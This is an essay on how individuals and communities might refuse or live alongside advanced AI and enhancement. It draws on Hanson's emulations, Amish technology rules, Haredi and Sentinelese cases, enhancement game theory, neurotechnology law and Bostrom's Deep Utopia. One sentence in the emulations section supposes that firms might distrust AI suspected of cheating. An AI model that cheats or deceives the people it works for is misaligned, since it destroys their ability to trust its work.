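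In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, works out what would happen to wages if people could be emulated on computers. Suppose an emulated person, or "em", costs $10 a day to run, including power, cooling and rent, and employers pay $200 a day for bookkeeping. Anyone who runs another copy of a good bookkeeper makes $190 a day, so people keep making copies until the pay falls to about $10. This happens even if nearly every bookkeeper refuses to be emulated, because copies of one who agrees can fill every vacancy.

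An em on $10 a day need not be hungry, ill or cold, because virtual food and scenery cost almost nothing. But it can't afford much leisure, since an hour of leisure uses as much computing as an hour of work. An em that spent its afternoons making chairs for pleasure would have to charge more for its morning's work, and would lose the job to a copy that worked all day. Hanson therefore expects ems to work for most of their waking hours.

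Hanson expects much of human life to stay familiar, because he assumes people will learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Ems, as he calls the copied minds, would fall in love, gossip and compete for status, and he thinks they would be more religious than people in rich countries are now. Bringing up children would become rare, since copying a trained adult is cheaper. Many ems would exist for a few hours to do one task, and Hanson thinks they would see the end as something like forgetting an afternoon. Most would be copies of the most productive people, fewer than a thousand in all, so a pastime such as hockey would be common only if some of those people loved it.

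Family life would suffer from the difference in speed. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a brain, so a ten-minute phone call to the bookkeeper's father would last almost a week for her copy. The copy could slow down to his speed, but its colleagues would get through a week of work in the meantime. People with ordinary bodies would live on their investments. Hanson expects the economy to double about every month, so a small holding might be plenty, but anyone who owned nothing would depend on charity.

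Hanson's assumption that ems (brain emulations) stay human is doubtful. Once a brain runs on a computer, an experimenter can change it, run it again and compare the results thousands of times. Employers would have a reason to look for changes that removed boredom or homesickness. Even mild editing would be enough to make ems unlike the hard-working people Hanson describes, who still gossip and pray. The Nation's essay predicts a more extreme change, in which uploaded people share memories until they merge into a single hive mind, but that goes far beyond any evidence.

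Most of the forecast also depends on emulations arriving before other AI that can do the same jobs. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had progressed towards human ability in twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At that rate, the rest would take centuries. This was reasonable evidence in 2016. Since then, language models have taken on much of the office work that he expected emulations to do, while nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm.

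The economics change if AI that isn't modelled on anyone's brain comes first. Suppose it can do the books for $1 a day. An em that costs $10 a day to run then can't cover that cost by bookkeeping, and nobody has a reason to copy bookkeepers by the million. Rich people might still have themselves copied to outlive their bodies, but their copies would live on savings and would need the law to protect those savings just as much as the bookkeeper does.

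Ems might still find work if employers trusted them more than other AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could provide much more trusted human thinking during the critical period when superintelligence is being developed. A firm might well pay $10 for a copy of someone honest instead of $1 for a machine it suspected of cheating, but only if the copy were ready in time. The Asimov Press essay's author at first hoped, like Pugnet, that human brains could help align AI, but is now less sure because AI is developing so fast.

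## How groups keep a way of life while others adopt the technology

Anyone can decline a brain implant or a copied mind, but a bookkeeper who does still has to earn a living among people who accepted. She might find that easier in a group that refuses together. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy, have turned down or altered many machines for more than a century while their neighbours adopted nearly all of them. Their history shows how a group can refuse technology and how much it needs from outsiders to do so.

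### How an Amish church decides on a device

The Amish use a good deal of technology. *Technology*, by Elizabethtown College's research center on the Amish, says they readily buy gas grills and shop tools but reject television, radio and personal computers, which they fear would bring in foreign values. Cars would scatter a community whose members now live within a buggy ride of one another. Most groups also refuse electricity from public lines but accept batteries, which a family can control. The historian Steven Nolt adds in *You hold the whole world in your hand* (2015) that a house wired to the grid can run any appliance, so its owners have in effect decided about all of them at once.

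Each church district, a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households, sets its own rules, called the *Ordnung* (German for "order"). Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* notes that these rules are usually unwritten. According to Nolt, members review them twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop can't decide for the others, but he manages the agenda, so he can delay a vote on something new or ignore the new thing while people try it out. Anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. Members decide much of this between reviews. When someone starts using a device that no rule clearly covers, the neighbours watch, and after months or years they either get used to it or ask the person to stop.

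The Amish also distinguish between using something and owning it. A man who may not own a car can hire a driver, but he has to ask, pay and wait, which keeps him dependent on other people. Rules are strictest in places where children spend time. The only technology in most Amish schools is a clock, a stove and a hand pump. A builder on a distant site, however, may use power tools that his church would forbid in a workshop at home.

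Amish rules on telephones have changed over time. Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, gave up their home telephones in 1910 after gossip over the lines caused quarrels. Families later put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. In the early 1990s, builders began carrying cell phones to sites that had no landline, and some churches tolerated this as a small extension of the old rule. Cell phones later added text messages, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access, so people who had tolerated a telephone now had internet access too. Nolt visited districts in three states that had settled the matter by accepting a wireless home phone, which carries calls but no texts or data. Members there who owned cell phones gave them up.

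Lindsay Ems, a media scholar who studied the Amish for three years, describes a similar compromise in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*. Ems visited a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews a day. The crews could use a "black-box phone", a landline telephone joined to a box that connects it to the cellular network and runs off a vehicle's lighter socket. The phone is awkward to carry, the whole crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the call, all by design. Allen Hoover, who belongs to a horse-and-buggy Mennonite church, has sold a computer since 2005 that handles documents and invoices but has no internet connection, sound or games. Plain believers, as the Amish and similar groups call themselves, disagree about whether it does too much or too little, and Hoover says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer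 service for the Amish* (2026) that it has not made him popular.

Ems repeatedly met members who owned cell phones despite their church's rule against it. She sees this as healthy room to adapt, but it might also mean the rule is weakening.

AI has now reached some of these communities, mainly through their businesses. Ian Wengerd, an Amish man in Holmes County, Ohio, employs about 30 people in metal fabrication. He says in Futurism's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." His relative Lewis, whose church bans smartphones, called ChatGPT from a flip phone to ask about an excavating machine, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. A local historian estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have web access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI, which would be fewer than 2,000 people in a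 settlement of about 40,000. They mostly limit AI to work, as they did with telephones. But Wengerd uses it to keep up with competitors, and his church can't remove that pressure.

### Why the Amish keep growing

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts the Amish population at 421,200 in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. Nearly all the growth comes from within the community, because couples have about five children on average and 85% or more of young people join the church as adults. Outsiders may join, but only several dozen have, according to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*.

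At those rates, two parents have an average of 4.25 children who join the group (5 × 0.85). If we ignore early deaths and people who never marry, the share who join could fall to about 40% before the next generation was no larger than the last. For that to happen, AI would have to draw away about 60% of young people, four times the share that modern America does now.

According to the profile, the population doubles about every 20 years. Doubling would take about 22 years at the average growth rate since 2017 and about 28 at last year's rate, though a single year is too short to establish a slowdown. *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (Donnermeyer, 2015) warns that some estimates count church districts instead of people. The number of districts has risen by 39% since 2017, faster than the number of people, so counting districts would currently exaggerate growth.

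The 85% retention rate includes both people who stay because they are happy and people who stay because they would lose too much by leaving, so it doesn't mean that 85% would choose Amish life from a full range of options. Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, which makes other careers harder to enter. Anyone who leaves after baptism may face shunning by family and friends, which Ems calls potentially devastating.

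### What the Amish need from outsiders

The Amish depend heavily on outsiders. They start new settlements partly to find good, affordable farmland. Where land is scarce, young people take jobs or open businesses in town, which draws them towards phones and computers, according to Peaceful Societies (2017). Amish furniture and building firms need outside customers. The Amish also refuse to fight and generally avoid lawsuits, so they rely on outside police and courts to protect their property.

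The Amish also need legal exemptions. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists three: military service, the requirement to attend school until sixteen, and Social Security, the American public pension system. The schooling exemption comes from *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin had fined three fathers $5 each for keeping their children out of high school. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers because the Amish had been a distinct religious community for nearly three centuries and already trained their children for life in it. The Court added that few other groups could make such a case, and that a personal philosophy like that of Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew from modern society to live by a pond, would not qualify.

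The Amish exemptions would not help everyone who wanted to live without AI. The Social Security exemption covers only religious groups that have existed since 1950 and look after their own dependents. A secular community that formed in 2030 to avoid AI could use neither exemption.

Officials can also shut such a group out without meaning to. Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, reportedly replaced its paper building permit application with an electronic one during the pandemic. Some Amish families built without permits, and a court jailed one man. The county later offered a paper form for an extra $50. This account, in CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit*, comes from the Amish congregations' lawyers, and the county would not comment on an ongoing case.

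### A community that lives partly on public money

Israel's Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, number about 1.4 million, roughly one Israeli in seven. Just over half of the men have jobs, compared with nearly nine in ten other Jewish men, because many study religious texts full time. Donations, state funding and their wives' wages support them. For decades the state also let them put off military service indefinitely. Haredi parties won much of this by trading their votes in parliament to governments that often needed them.

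Public support has changed with politics. Israel cut child allowances in 2003, and the share of Haredi men with jobs rose from under 40% to about half by 2015, though the cut was not the only cause. In June 2024, with the country at war and short of soldiers, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for exempting religious students from the draft. It also barred the state from funding religious academies for students who should have been serving.

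Haredim in the United States are now arguing about AI. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* reports that leaders met in New Jersey in January 2026, planned a communal fast against it and discussed how to keep it out of schools and homes. Other Haredi groups mocked the idea, and no central authority could impose it. In May the head of the Satmar dynasty, a large Hasidic group, warned that "kosher phones", which are restricted for religious users, were no longer safe. He told his followers to avoid phones with preinstalled AI apps. The Amish had the same trouble with cell phones, which changed after people had accepted them. Software updates make this worse because they can add AI overnight to a device that a community approved years ago.

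### A people whom outsiders may not visit

The Sentinelese hunt, fish and gather on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal. Estimates of their number range from about 50 to 200. India forbids anyone to come within about five nautical miles of the island, mainly because the islanders probably lack immunity to common diseases. In 2018 they killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. Police arrested the fishermen who had taken him there but left the islanders alone.

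India leaves the Sentinelese alone even though it is vastly more powerful and they can't vote, bargain or withhold anything it needs. Their case shows that a weak people can survive beside a strong one, but it is an exception. The neighbouring Great Andamanese numbered several thousand when Britain set up a penal colony on their islands in 1858, and about 50 remain, mainly because of diseases the newcomers brought.

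### Which supports would survive advanced AI

| What the group needs | Amish | Israeli Haredim | Sentinelese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living | Farms and outside customers | Wages, donations, public money | Hunting, fishing, gathering |
| Space | Land at prices they can pay | Homes near their own schools and synagogues | An island to themselves |
| Help from a state | Police and legal exemptions | Funding and legal exemptions | A ban on visitors |
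| Young people who stay | Large families, 85% join | Large families, separate schools | No contact with alternatives |

If AI ran the surrounding economy, the Amish would probably lose their outside customers before any other support. Some buyers would still want a chair because an Amish carpenter made it, but few people care who cut a metal bracket. Amish families could go back to growing their own food, as most once did, and would then depend much less on wages.

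The Amish would still need land. If data centres raised the value of an $800,000 farm to $8 million, a 1% property tax would rise from $8,000 a year to $80,000. Most American states tax farmland according to what it can grow instead of what it would sell for, and keeping that rule might matter more to them than any exemption they have now. It wouldn't help their children buy farms, though, and their population needs more farms every generation.

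A state that drew its revenue from AI could more easily afford to support people who study all day. It would also have less reason to resent them. Israel wanted Haredi men as workers and soldiers, and Wisconsin argued that Amish children needed more schooling to support themselves, but both reasons would be much weaker if machines did the work and the fighting. However, Haredi parties got their funding because governments needed their votes. If elections mattered less, the state could easily ignore Haredim, even if supporting them cost little.

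The Sentinelese would lose least, since they don't buy or sell anything. They would be safe as long as whoever controlled the region wanted to leave them alone or had no use for their island. A government can later find a use for such an island, as India did with Great Nicobar, farther south. Great Nicobar is home to the Shompen, a few hundred people who mostly avoid outsiders. In 2022 India approved a port, an airport, a power station and a new town there. The government says it will protect the Shompen.

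AI might also let far more people live this way. About one in every 800 Americans is Amish, and if half the country joined them, there would be too few people to staff the hospitals and police forces they rely on. Machines could do that work for any number of refusers, but the refusers would then depend entirely on whoever ran the machines. Their way of life would remain possible but have very little influence.

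### Why one person finds it hard to refuse

Most people don't belong to a group with rules about technology. Suppose the bookkeeper and an equally good rival apply for a post that is worth 10 to whoever gets it. An enhancement costs 3, and anyone who has it will beat anyone who doesn't. If both or neither have it, each has an even chance. After paying for any enhancement, their average gains are as follows:

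| | Rival refuses | Rival enhances |
|---|---|---|
| **Bookkeeper refuses** | 5 each | 0 for her, 7 for the rival |
| **Bookkeeper enhances** | 7 for her, 0 for the rival | 2 each |

If her rival refuses, she gets 7 by enhancing and 5 by refusing. If her rival enhances, she gets 2 by enhancing and nothing by refusing. So each should enhance whatever the other does. They end up with 2 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had refused. The same thing happens at any price below 5, which is half the value of the post.

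With ten applicants, however, only three would enhance. Each would have a one-in-three chance of 10, which is worth slightly more than the 3 they give up to enhance. A fourth wouldn't enhance, because her chance would be worth only 2.5. The seven who didn't enhance would have no chance. Enhancement may therefore shut most people out of a crowded contest instead of spreading to everyone.

All this assumes that the benefit is positional, meaning it comes only from being ahead of others. If the enhancement also cured migraines, and each applicant valued that at 4, both would get 6 when both had it, compared with 5 when neither did. The race does no harm when the enhancement is worth more in itself than its price. Spectacles are worth buying even if everyone else has them, and a vaccine even protects people who refuse it. Many enhancements would have both kinds of benefit. A better memory would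 help a student win a medical school place at another applicant's expense, but it would later help her patients without disadvantaging anyone.

The model also fails if AI does the job better than either applicant. Then there is no post to win, and anyone who enhanced has wasted 3. Advanced AI could therefore weaken the pressure to enhance for ordinary office work, but it would remain wherever people compete only with people, as in sport, elections and exams.

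Two rivals could agree to refuse, but each would gain 2 by secretly breaking the agreement, so somebody has to enforce it. An Amish district does this for its members. If the rules forbid a power saw, two Amish carpenters both do without it, and each can see whether the other is cheating. The rules don't apply to competitors who aren't Amish, which is why the pressure is greatest on businesses. A ban on implants would be harder to enforce than a ban on saws, because neighbours might not be able to tell who had one. Sports bodies have a similar problem with drugs and have to rely on tests.

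### How smartphones became hard to refuse

According to the Pew Research Center, 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011, and about 91% did by 2025. Most people bought one because it was useful, not to get ahead of anyone. But people who never wanted one also came under pressure to get one, because the alternatives began to disappear. Suppose a bank branch costs $200,000 a year to run and serves 2,000 customers, or $100 per customer. If 1,800 of them switch to an app, the cost rises to $1,000 for each of the remaining 200, and the bank closes the branch. Those 200 lose their branch because too few customers are left to share its cost, not because anyone outcompeted them. The Amish in Minnesota faced a similar problem when the county moved its permits online.

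Friends also create pressure to use a technology. In a study released in 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave social media for four weeks. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Many of them were apparently using something they wished did not exist because being the only one without it would be worse. College students may be unusually sensitive to this, and giving up an app for a month is a much smaller matter than deciding about surgery. Still, the study is direct evidence that wide use of a product doesn't prove its users are glad it exists.

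### What the law protects

No country appears to give people a general right to remain unenhanced, but several places protect parts of such a right. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court applied the amendment to Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for reading brain signals. Emotiv had kept the data of Guido Girardi, a customer and former senator who had promoted the amendment, and the court ordered the company to delete it. The amendment helps people who use such devices keep their data private, but it does not protect someone who loses a job for refusing to use one.

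UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, comes closer to addressing the problem. In November 2025, its member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that rejects both explicit and implicit coercion. The recommendation says employers should use neurotechnology only with workers who have chosen to take part and are free to withdraw at any time, and healthy children should not use it to improve their performance. It is much vaguer on enhancement for adults, asking only that government policies not worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes the recommendation as non-binding guidance, so it has legal force only where governments turn it into law.

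Even a binding ban on coercion would leave most of the competitive pressure in place. Since 2006, Wisconsin has banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. In 2017 a company there legally offered its staff chips that opened doors and paid for snacks, and dozens accepted. An employer who never mentions implants can still promote whoever works fastest. American law also forbids employers to use genetic information, but that ban works partly because employers can't see an applicant's genes, whereas they can see how much work a person does.

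Two Swiss cantons have responded to the disappearance of non-digital alternatives by adding a right to "digital integrity" to their constitutions, Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024. Geneva's includes a right to an offline life and passed with 94% of the vote, according to *Victory in Geneva! The Right to Digital Integrity incorporated into the constitution* by Nym, a privacy software company. One of Nym's executives campaigned for the change. In Neuchâtel, supporters wanted residents to still be able to contact a human being in the administration, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*. A rule like that would have helped the Amish in Minnesota.

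The majorities are less impressive than they look. *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (The Swiss Times, 2024) reports 91.51% in favour on a turnout of 28.74%, so only about a quarter of the electorate voted yes. In November 2025, Zurich voters rejected both a similar initiative and the cantonal parliament's counter-proposal (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Zurich's government had objected that a canton can't regulate relations between private parties (minutes in Kantonsrat Zürich, *Kantonale Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»*, 2025). If that is right, a canton can't stop a bank from insisting on an app, even though it can make its own tax office accept paper.

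In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to "cognitive liberty", which would protect people's freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it. These two freedoms can conflict when people compete for a job. If a bookkeeper's rival is free to enhance his abilities with neurotechnology, she can refuse to do the same only by giving up her chance of the job. To protect her fully, the law would have to limit what he could gain from his enhancement, perhaps by reserving some jobs for unenhanced people, as sport reserves its prizes for athletes who don't take drugs.

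### What the public says it would accept

Most Americans say they would refuse an implant meant to make them think better. In November 2021, Pew asked 10,260 US adults about brain chips that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Of those surveyed, 78% would not want one and 20% would. Widespread use would be bad for society according to 56% and good according to 13%, and the rest weren't sure. Yet 77% favoured implants that would help paralysed people move, so respondents object to the purpose more than to the surgery.

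When Pew surveyed 4,726 adults in 2016, 32% said they would want an implant that improved their concentration and ability to process information. The questions were worded differently, so the fall to 20% in the later survey may not reflect a change in opinion. Highly religious people were warier than others in 2016, which suggests that religious communities might be among the likeliest to refuse as a group.

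Both surveys predate Neuralink's first patient, and they asked people what they wanted when nobody they knew had such an implant. Someone who sincerely says no might still say yes once two of her colleagues have one, just as the students stayed on TikTok.

In two 2025 surveys, most US adults favored limits on AI. In spring, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% wanted it as fast as possible. The Gallup figure is the better guide because the institute campaigns for such limits and its 64%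 combines people who want to wait with people who want a permanent ban. But Gallup described the drawback of rules only vaguely, as slower development, and fewer people might have chosen them if the question had mentioned a delayed cancer treatment.

People who use AI can want limits on it without being hypocrites. Someone who uses a chatbot because her colleagues do has good reason to support a rule that applies to the whole group, even though she would gain nothing by stopping on her own.

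## Whether activities keep their point when machines do them better

A law or a strict community can leave the bookkeeper free to make chairs, play hockey and bring up her own children, but it can't make these things seem worth doing. If a machine could make a better chair in a minute, she might stop making chairs without anyone telling her to.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if advanced AI went well. He assumes that researchers have solved alignment, politics works and everybody has plenty. Nobody then needs human effort for any practical purpose. He calls this condition redundancy and distinguishes a shallow form from a deep one.

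### From losing the job to losing the hobby

In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, but people still have good reasons to do other things. Bostrom considers this a fairly superficial problem. A society could solve it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, which would mean rewriting the school curriculum, according to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*.

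Deep redundancy also affects the hobbies, because many of them are partly means to something else. If an AI predicts the bookkeeper's taste better than she does, she gets nicer clothes by letting it shop for her. Learning keeps its point longer, because loading a skill into a brain is so hard. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says this looks like a task for a mature superintelligence. Once a machine could load skills into her brain, she would no longer need to study Spanish to speak it.

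Technology could remove most of a person's reasons to exercise. Suppose a woman plays hockey to keep fit. *Deep Utopia* (Hammerton, 2024), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, describes his idea that tiny robots could condition her body while she slept. She might answer that she also plays because she feels relaxed afterwards, but brain technology could give her that feeling without the match. The only reason left is that she likes playing, and that may not be enough to make her go out and play in winter.

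An activity can disappear even though people still enjoy it. Suppose a hockey player gets 3 units of enjoyment and 4 of fitness from a match, minus 5 for the effort and cold. She plays because the net benefit is 2. If a pill supplies the fitness, the net benefit falls to -2 and she stays at home, although she likes hockey as much as ever. But she would be less tired if she didn't have a job. If that reduced the burden of effort and cold from 5 to 2, the net benefit would be 1 even with the pill, and she would keep playing. So Bostrom's argument doesn't tell us which hobbies would end, since people would have more time and energy for all of them.

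His other main example is parenting. An AI might change nappies, teach and comfort a child better than any parent could. If so, Bostrom writes, a parent would be slightly harming the child "whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Even parents who raised their children themselves would spend only a small part of their lives doing it, because people in that world live for a very long time, as Chace notes in his review of the book. Twenty years of child-rearing would be 2% of a thousand-year life.

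The claim about harm assumes that an AI can provide everything that is good for a child, such as patience and well-judged lessons. If it is also good for a child to be looked after by her own mother, the AI can't provide that. Bostrom partly accepts this. He told Bi that relationships are among the areas where purpose is more likely to survive, because there is value in continuing a bond between two particular people. Even if a robot replaced a parent and nobody noticed, he said, anyone who cares about truth in relationships might think something had been lost. This gives the bookkeeper a reason to be with her children, though perhaps not to change every nappy herself.

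### Purposes that might remain

The first three of Bostrom's five defences against futility are pleasure, experience with richer content (such as delight in a piece of music or a proof), and activity that people value for its own sake. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture drug addicts.

The fourth is artificial purpose, which he illustrates with golf in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). A golfer's aim is to get a ball into eighteen holes by hitting it with a club herself, which is why she doesn't just carry it there. No machine can achieve that aim for her.

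The fifth kind of purpose comes from other people. If the bookkeeper wants to please her father, and he wants her to write his birthday speech herself, she has a real reason to write it, and no machine can do it for her. Many traditions also require people to take part themselves, as a congregation must do to keep up its worship, even if it could send robots to church.

Friends could also create such reasons deliberately. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and finds the idea gimmicky. He is right about the pledge, but the father's wish isn't a gimmick, because he already wanted his daughter to write the speech. His wish is a weaker reason in Bostrom's utopia, though, because people there can edit their own minds. If the father could take a pill that made him equally happy with a machine's speech, asking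 his daughter to write one would begin to look selfish.

Chace recounts Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to love carving chair legs. He has carved hundreds of thousands of them and is never bored. Bostrom argues that technology can abolish the feeling of boredom without making a life less boring. The bookkeeper's chairs seem different, partly because she makes them for people who will sit on them.

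Some philosophers would say that a person must do real good for her life to be meaningful. Hammerton explains that in the theory of Thaddeus Metz, a leading writer on the subject, a meaningful life must produce value, which people could not do if machines made them fully redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good wouldn't be enough. Hammerton replies that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure against lost meaning, which one would have to do to judge whether the pleasure made up for the loss.

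Bostrom also suspects that urgent needs now keep us from noticing subtler values. If nobody were hungry or ill, honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a pleasing shape might matter more. In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks what today's Western academics would want in a distant future and says little about honour or having many descendants. Values will change, so what would satisfy us may matter little to the people who live then, but it still matters to anyone alive now who has to decide whether to want such a future.

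### Whether play can fill a life

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already described a world of artificial purposes in *The Grasshopper* (1978). His definition of playing a game has four parts:

1. The player tries to bring about some state of affairs that one could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a net.
2. She uses only the means that the rules allow.
3. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones.
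4. She accepts the rules just because they make the activity possible.

Suits's short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By this definition, a bookkeeper who adds up columns by hand is playing if she has software but wants the challenge, and isn't if her firm can't afford software and she has no easier way. People already do something similar at the Microsoft Excel World Championship, where contestants race to solve spreadsheet problems. It held its 2023 and 2024 finals in an esports arena in Las Vegas.

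By Suits's definition of a game, better machines need not spoil one. Players already reject more efficient ways of reaching the goal, and using a machine is another such way. Suits thought that people who had everything they needed would turn carpentry and even science into games, working out answers they could have looked up.

Such a life would offer plenty of variety and regular success. Online chess sites pair players of similar strength, so a beginner can win about as often as a grandmaster. Games also create real obligations. If the bookkeeper's team has no substitutes and she stays home, her ten teammates have to play one short, which is bad for them even if the match is unimportant.

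*What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that games only imitate what makes other activities meaningful. A warehouse manager cares about his work because other people's livelihoods depend on it, and a perfect simulation of the warehouse would leave that out. The essay seems right about what the manager would lose, but it doesn't follow that a player's sense of achievement is false, since a hockey player who scores a difficult goal really has scored it.

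The essay also argues that free time won't turn people into players, artists or readers unless someone taught them when they were young. It cites a fall in the share of Americans who read a book for pleasure, from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022. The author runs an institute that teaches through discussion, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but an older case supports it. When the only factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, almost everyone lost their work. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half over two years, although people had far more time to read. The villagers were also poor and frightened, so their case is weak evidence of how people with money would use free time.

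Better knowledge could damage some games. Alexander imagines scientists who could calculate exactly how much anyone could lift after a given amount of training. A weightlifting contest would then have little suspense, and if athletes could buy better bodies, they would mostly compete over which bodies the rules allowed. Team games would suffer less because small accidents affect the outcome. Organisers can also change a game that has become predictable.

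Suits himself raises the most serious doubt at the end of his book, where the Grasshopper fears that most people wouldn't think life worth living if they believed they were only playing. They want to believe that they are providing for a family or discovering something new. A person who feels this way can play golf happily on Saturday because she does something useful from Monday to Friday. We would have to study people, rather than rely on a definition of games, to learn whether she could play happily all week.

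### Danaher's cyborgs and virtual worlds

In *Automation and utopia* (2019), John Danaher, a legal scholar at Galway, welcomes the end of work because he thinks work makes most people miserable. He compares two ways of living afterwards. In a "cyborg utopia", people join themselves to machines so that they can keep up with them. In a "virtual utopia", they leave the practical work to machines and devote themselves to games and invented worlds. Synapse Analytics' *Automation of Labor* quotes his definition of a utopia as something achievable that leaves everyone affected better off without violating anyone's rights.

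Danaher argues at length that if people became cyborgs, they would keep solving real problems and always have new abilities to strive for. But he thinks this could preserve much of what is bad about work, because people who could compete with machines again would have to keep competing. It also depends on technology that may be a long way off and could change people in ways they would regret.

He therefore ranks the virtual utopia first. He counts a chess tournament as virtual, even without a headset, because its outcome matters mainly within the tournament. Vector's *Automation and Utopia* lists the merits he claims for this life: people stay active, they can choose different worlds, the arrangement is stable, and they keep a meaningful connection with the real world.

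The ranking is persuasive if somebody can be trusted to run the practical world. The bookkeeper could start living in the virtual utopia tomorrow, without an implant, whereas a merged person would probably be useful only briefly before AI overtook her too. But the claim that the virtual utopia is stable is doubtful, because people there keep the point of their activities by giving up influence over the world that supplies their food and electricity.

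### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against living for experiences alone. It describes a machine that could give people any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes in their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse, because they want to do things rather than just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to have contact with a reality that people haven't made.

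If Nozick is right, the bookkeeper has a good reason to go on making chairs. She wants to make a chair herself, and a machine that makes a better one does not satisfy that desire. Nozick's argument is also a weaker objection to Danaher's virtual worlds than it first seems, because people in them know the worlds are virtual, make real choices and meet real people.

In *Two Puzzles*, the philosopher Richard Kraut (2024) holds instead that well-being lies in felt experience. He builds on Aristotle's remark that nobody would envy a virtuous person who slept through his whole life. Aristotle concluded that a good life requires activity, but Kraut thinks the remark points to the importance of experience. Theunissen, commenting on the argument, says Kraut tries to narrow the gap between doing something and having the experience of doing it. Where a gap remains, Kraut thinks activity matters only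 for what it adds to conscious experience. On this view, making a chair would be as good for the bookkeeper as it ever was, provided it felt the same. But a perfect illusion of making one would be equally good, which many people find hard to accept.

Experiments suggest that people refuse the experience machine for several reasons. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of participants would enter it, but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their overall functioning. Some of the resistance must therefore be to the tank and electrodes.

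In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment by asking American students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could either stay or return to their real lives. He told each group something different about those lives.

| What students heard about their real life | Would stay | Would return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
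| They are a rich artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of the students should have wanted to return to it. De Brigard suggests that people mostly prefer the life they already have, which would explain why they refuse both to enter the machine and to leave it for Monaco. The groups were small, so a gap like that between 46% and 50% is not meaningful. The students may also have felt loyal to the family and friends they knew, even after learning that these were illusions.

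The bookkeeper may recoil from a life of games only because it isn't her life now. Her grandchildren might recoil just as strongly from office work, and neither reaction would show which life is better.

### People who cannot work, or need not

Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) compared paid work with cash in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have few chances to earn money. One group got a weekly payment, another got work that paid the same amount, and a third got neither. The workers recorded their neighbours' daily activities. The work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to do it for nothing.

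This is strong evidence that a job can do more for people than its wage does, even for people who badly need the money, but it doesn't show why. The workers had somewhere to go and people to talk to, and they may have believed that the researchers needed the information. A choir could also provide a place to go and company, but only real usefulness could supply that belief. The refugees also had few other ways to fill a day, and the experiment lasted only a couple of months.

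A large American trial, which Altman helped to fund, studied people with more options. From late 2020, a thousand low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while two thousand others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week and the share of people with jobs by two percentage points. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Sarah Miller and colleagues found that recipients' stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second.

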